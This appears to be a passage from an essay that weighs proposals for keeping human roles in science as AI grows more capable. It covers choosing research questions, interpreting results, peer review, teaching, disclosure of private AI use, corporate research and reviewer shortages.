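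Branas and Levine defend the rule mainly by arguing that machines "fundamentally recycle" what people trained them on, so their questions would become more and more derivative. This reason would not apply to a superintelligence, which would ask better questions than people do. Branas and Levine also argue that science corrects itself because many people work independently, and that simulated diversity inside one system is no substitute for competing human approaches. Heidari and Mohseni think more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. That could produce a wider range of hypotheses, but it would not protect against a flaw that all the machines shared.

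In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Raul Jimenez and colleagues divide the work by how original it is. AI would explore ideas already latent in existing knowledge, which they call "the adjacent possible", a term borrowed from Stuart Kauffman. People would create new concepts, decide which possibilities matter and take responsibility for where research goes. Jimenez and colleagues admit that perhaps the overwhelming majority of today's papers explore the adjacent possible, so this division would leave most scientists with much less to do even if it held. It would not hold after superintelligence, because machines would also be better at inventing concepts.

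They also recommend that a person explicitly authorise any physical experiment that an AI starts, any irreversible intervention, and the release of any AI agent that can modify itself. This rule would be useful for as long as nobody could verify the machines' aims, however good the machines were at research.

Mathematicians have focused more on credit and responsibility. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The 16 members of its working group want human authors alone to be responsible for the correctness of their results and citations, whatever tools they used. They suggest that professional organisations require human descriptions of the central arguments that machines find. They also want mathematicians to keep shaping the direction of their field,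 and fear that companies will favour questions that suit automation over those that experts consider deep.

Some of the working group's concerns, such as plausible but mistaken proofs and missing citations, are about faults that better machines wouldn't have. Its concerns about understanding and autonomy would remain. Responsibility is harder to classify. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) argues that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions, and greater skill alone wouldn't change that. But taking responsibility for a result doesn't give a person the ability to check it. An author who took responsibility for the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof could do little more than point out that Lean had accepted them.

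In *AI will reorganize science* (PNAS, 2026), Hochberg and Thrall warn that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators. Heidari and Mohseni cite the paper to support their own recommendations that journals keep human judgment mandatory in peer review and that institutions reward mentorship as the apprenticeship through which scientists pass their judgment to the next generation. Mandatory human judgment would make sense after superintelligence only if reviewers did something other than catch errors, such as testing whether people can follow a paper.

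Tomašev and colleagues envisage an economy in which researchers and AI agents trade and negotiate over scarce resources such as laboratory time, rather than one in which tasks are reserved in this way. Under strong automation, human researchers would have little labour to sell in this market. They could still influence it with money, but then the richest people would have the most say. Heidari and Mohseni want the affected public to set priorities instead.

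### Which roles would last

These proposals leave people with five main roles. A role is transitional if it will lose its purpose once machines do the work better, and stable if it will not. Most of the roles are a mixture:

| Role | The stable part | The transitional part |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser of questions | Deciding which answers are worth having | Predicting which questions will lead somewhere |
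| Interpreter | Deciding what a finding means for human ends | Working out what the data show |
| Reviewer | Testing whether people can follow and contest a result | Finding errors |
| Teacher | Working alongside students and admitting them to the community | Explaining, and setting exercises |
| Amateur researcher | All of it | None |

**Choosing questions** is a stable role for people because their values determine what they want to know, but it needn't be a job for scientists, or for many people. Scientists already share some of this work with machines. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it what to investigate, but those developing a specific question usually supplied the question themselves. If scientists came to follow the suggestions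 they asked for, people would give up the choice of direction, where their values matter most, and keep only the details. However, the study describes requests, and scientists may have rejected many of the suggestions.

**Interpreting results** includes working out what the data show and deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and one scientist often does both today. A machine could take over the analysis. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable, as with the food additive, would remain a human role, but it would pass largely from scientists to the citizens who bear the risk. Scientists would still need to understand the finding well enough to advise those citizens independently of the machine.

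**Reviewing** is already changing. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI review ranked above the human one in at least 87% of pairs in every area they examined. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* describes the journal *NEJM AI*'s plan to reach decisions within seven days using the opinions of an associate editor and two AI models. For now, a human expert compares their own opinion with the AI's.

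Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can help authors improve their papers, but thinks the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. Today's AI reviewers also differ less from one another than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that, in reviews of *Nature*-family papers, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. A superintelligence could presumably produce reviews as varied as an editor wanted, so finding errors remains a transitional role for people.

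Much of today's **teaching** would pass to machines that explain better. Some students would still want a particular person's company, and a community that wanted human members would have to decide whom to admit. Braverman also sees a reason to teach mathematics to people who will never do research. He thinks nobody could govern a world where machines do most of the thinking if everyone blindly deferred to them, so he regards mathematically trained people throughout industry, government and daily life as "defense in depth".

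**Amateur research** is the most stable role because it never depended on anyone needing the results. Braverman writes that the value of human mathematics lies in people's engagement with it, whether for insight, sport or the joy of the craft. But amateurs study what interests them, and more of them would probably pick prime numbers than the safety of food additives. A society that wanted human experts in dull but important subjects would have to pay them.

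### Private use of AI

Most of these rules are hard to enforce, because nobody can see whether the biologist formed her own interpretation before she asked the machine for one. A manuscript may look the same to an editor whether a person or a machine thought of the question. Branas and Levine want journals to treat undisclosed use of generative AI as possible grounds for rejection or retraction, but journals would have to discover it first. Jimenez and colleagues consider today's voluntary disclosures impossible to police. They suggest that authors provide machine-readable records of what their AI agents did, along with programs that let others rerun the work. Such records could expose a false account of an analysis, but they wouldn't show whether someone had discussed ideas with an AI in private.

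Heidari and Mohseni would therefore apply rules about the order of human and AI work only in supervised settings, such as courses and examinations. Elsewhere, they want colleagues to test whether the researcher can answer for her work without AI. This test handles one kind of cheating well, because a student who secretly uses a machine until she can explain every step of her thesis has acquired the understanding her examiners wanted.

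Human direction is harder to test, since the biologist could give excellent reasons for her question and still accept the machine's top-ranked option every time. Making a named researcher answer for the choice gives others someone to question or blame, but they still can't tell whether she made it herself. They could learn more by planting proposals she ought to reject and seeing whether she does, as they could with a committee.

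### Companies outside academic rules

A university can refuse to give a doctorate to a student who can't explain her thesis, but it can't hold OpenAI to that standard. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that their recommendations are not sufficient, because companies are not bound by academic norms in the same way. The Leiden working group writes that mathematicians have a recognised place in academic and public policymaking but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly shapes their field.

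The working group wants mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, since press releases and blog posts can't replace community scrutiny. Companies use mathematical results to advertise their systems, so mathematicians have some influence by withholding praise. But investors and journalists don't have to wait for peer review, and a proof verified in Lean is correct whether or not a journal publishes it.

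Governments have more power, and the working group asks them to regulate the industry and pay for public computing. Rules about what companies release and fund would be easier to enforce than rules about how researchers think. For example, governments could require companies to release machine-checkable proofs and to help pay for understanding them. Heidari and Mohseni approve of both practices. Governments could also enforce a limit on how fast companies may publish, but in medicine it could delay treatments.

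### Too few human reviewers

Even if everyone followed the rules, there might not be enough people to review the papers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI, a leading AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. If every paper needs three reviews, each member has to write about three. With ten times as many papers and the same committee, each member would have to write about 31. At five hours per review, that is nearly four weeks of full-time work, usually unpaid.

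*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns of a closed loop in which AI writes, reviews, accepts and cites papers, with little connection to human judgment. Heidari and Mohseni propose limiting how many papers each author may submit. That might not be enough, because AI could let people who used to write together write alone. Even with a limit of one paper each, AAAI's 75,000 authors could submit 75,000 papers, more than two and a half times as many as the conference received.

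Journals could save human reviewers for papers that people want to add to the record of what humans understand. Machines would check everything else, which would be labeled as not yet explained by anyone.
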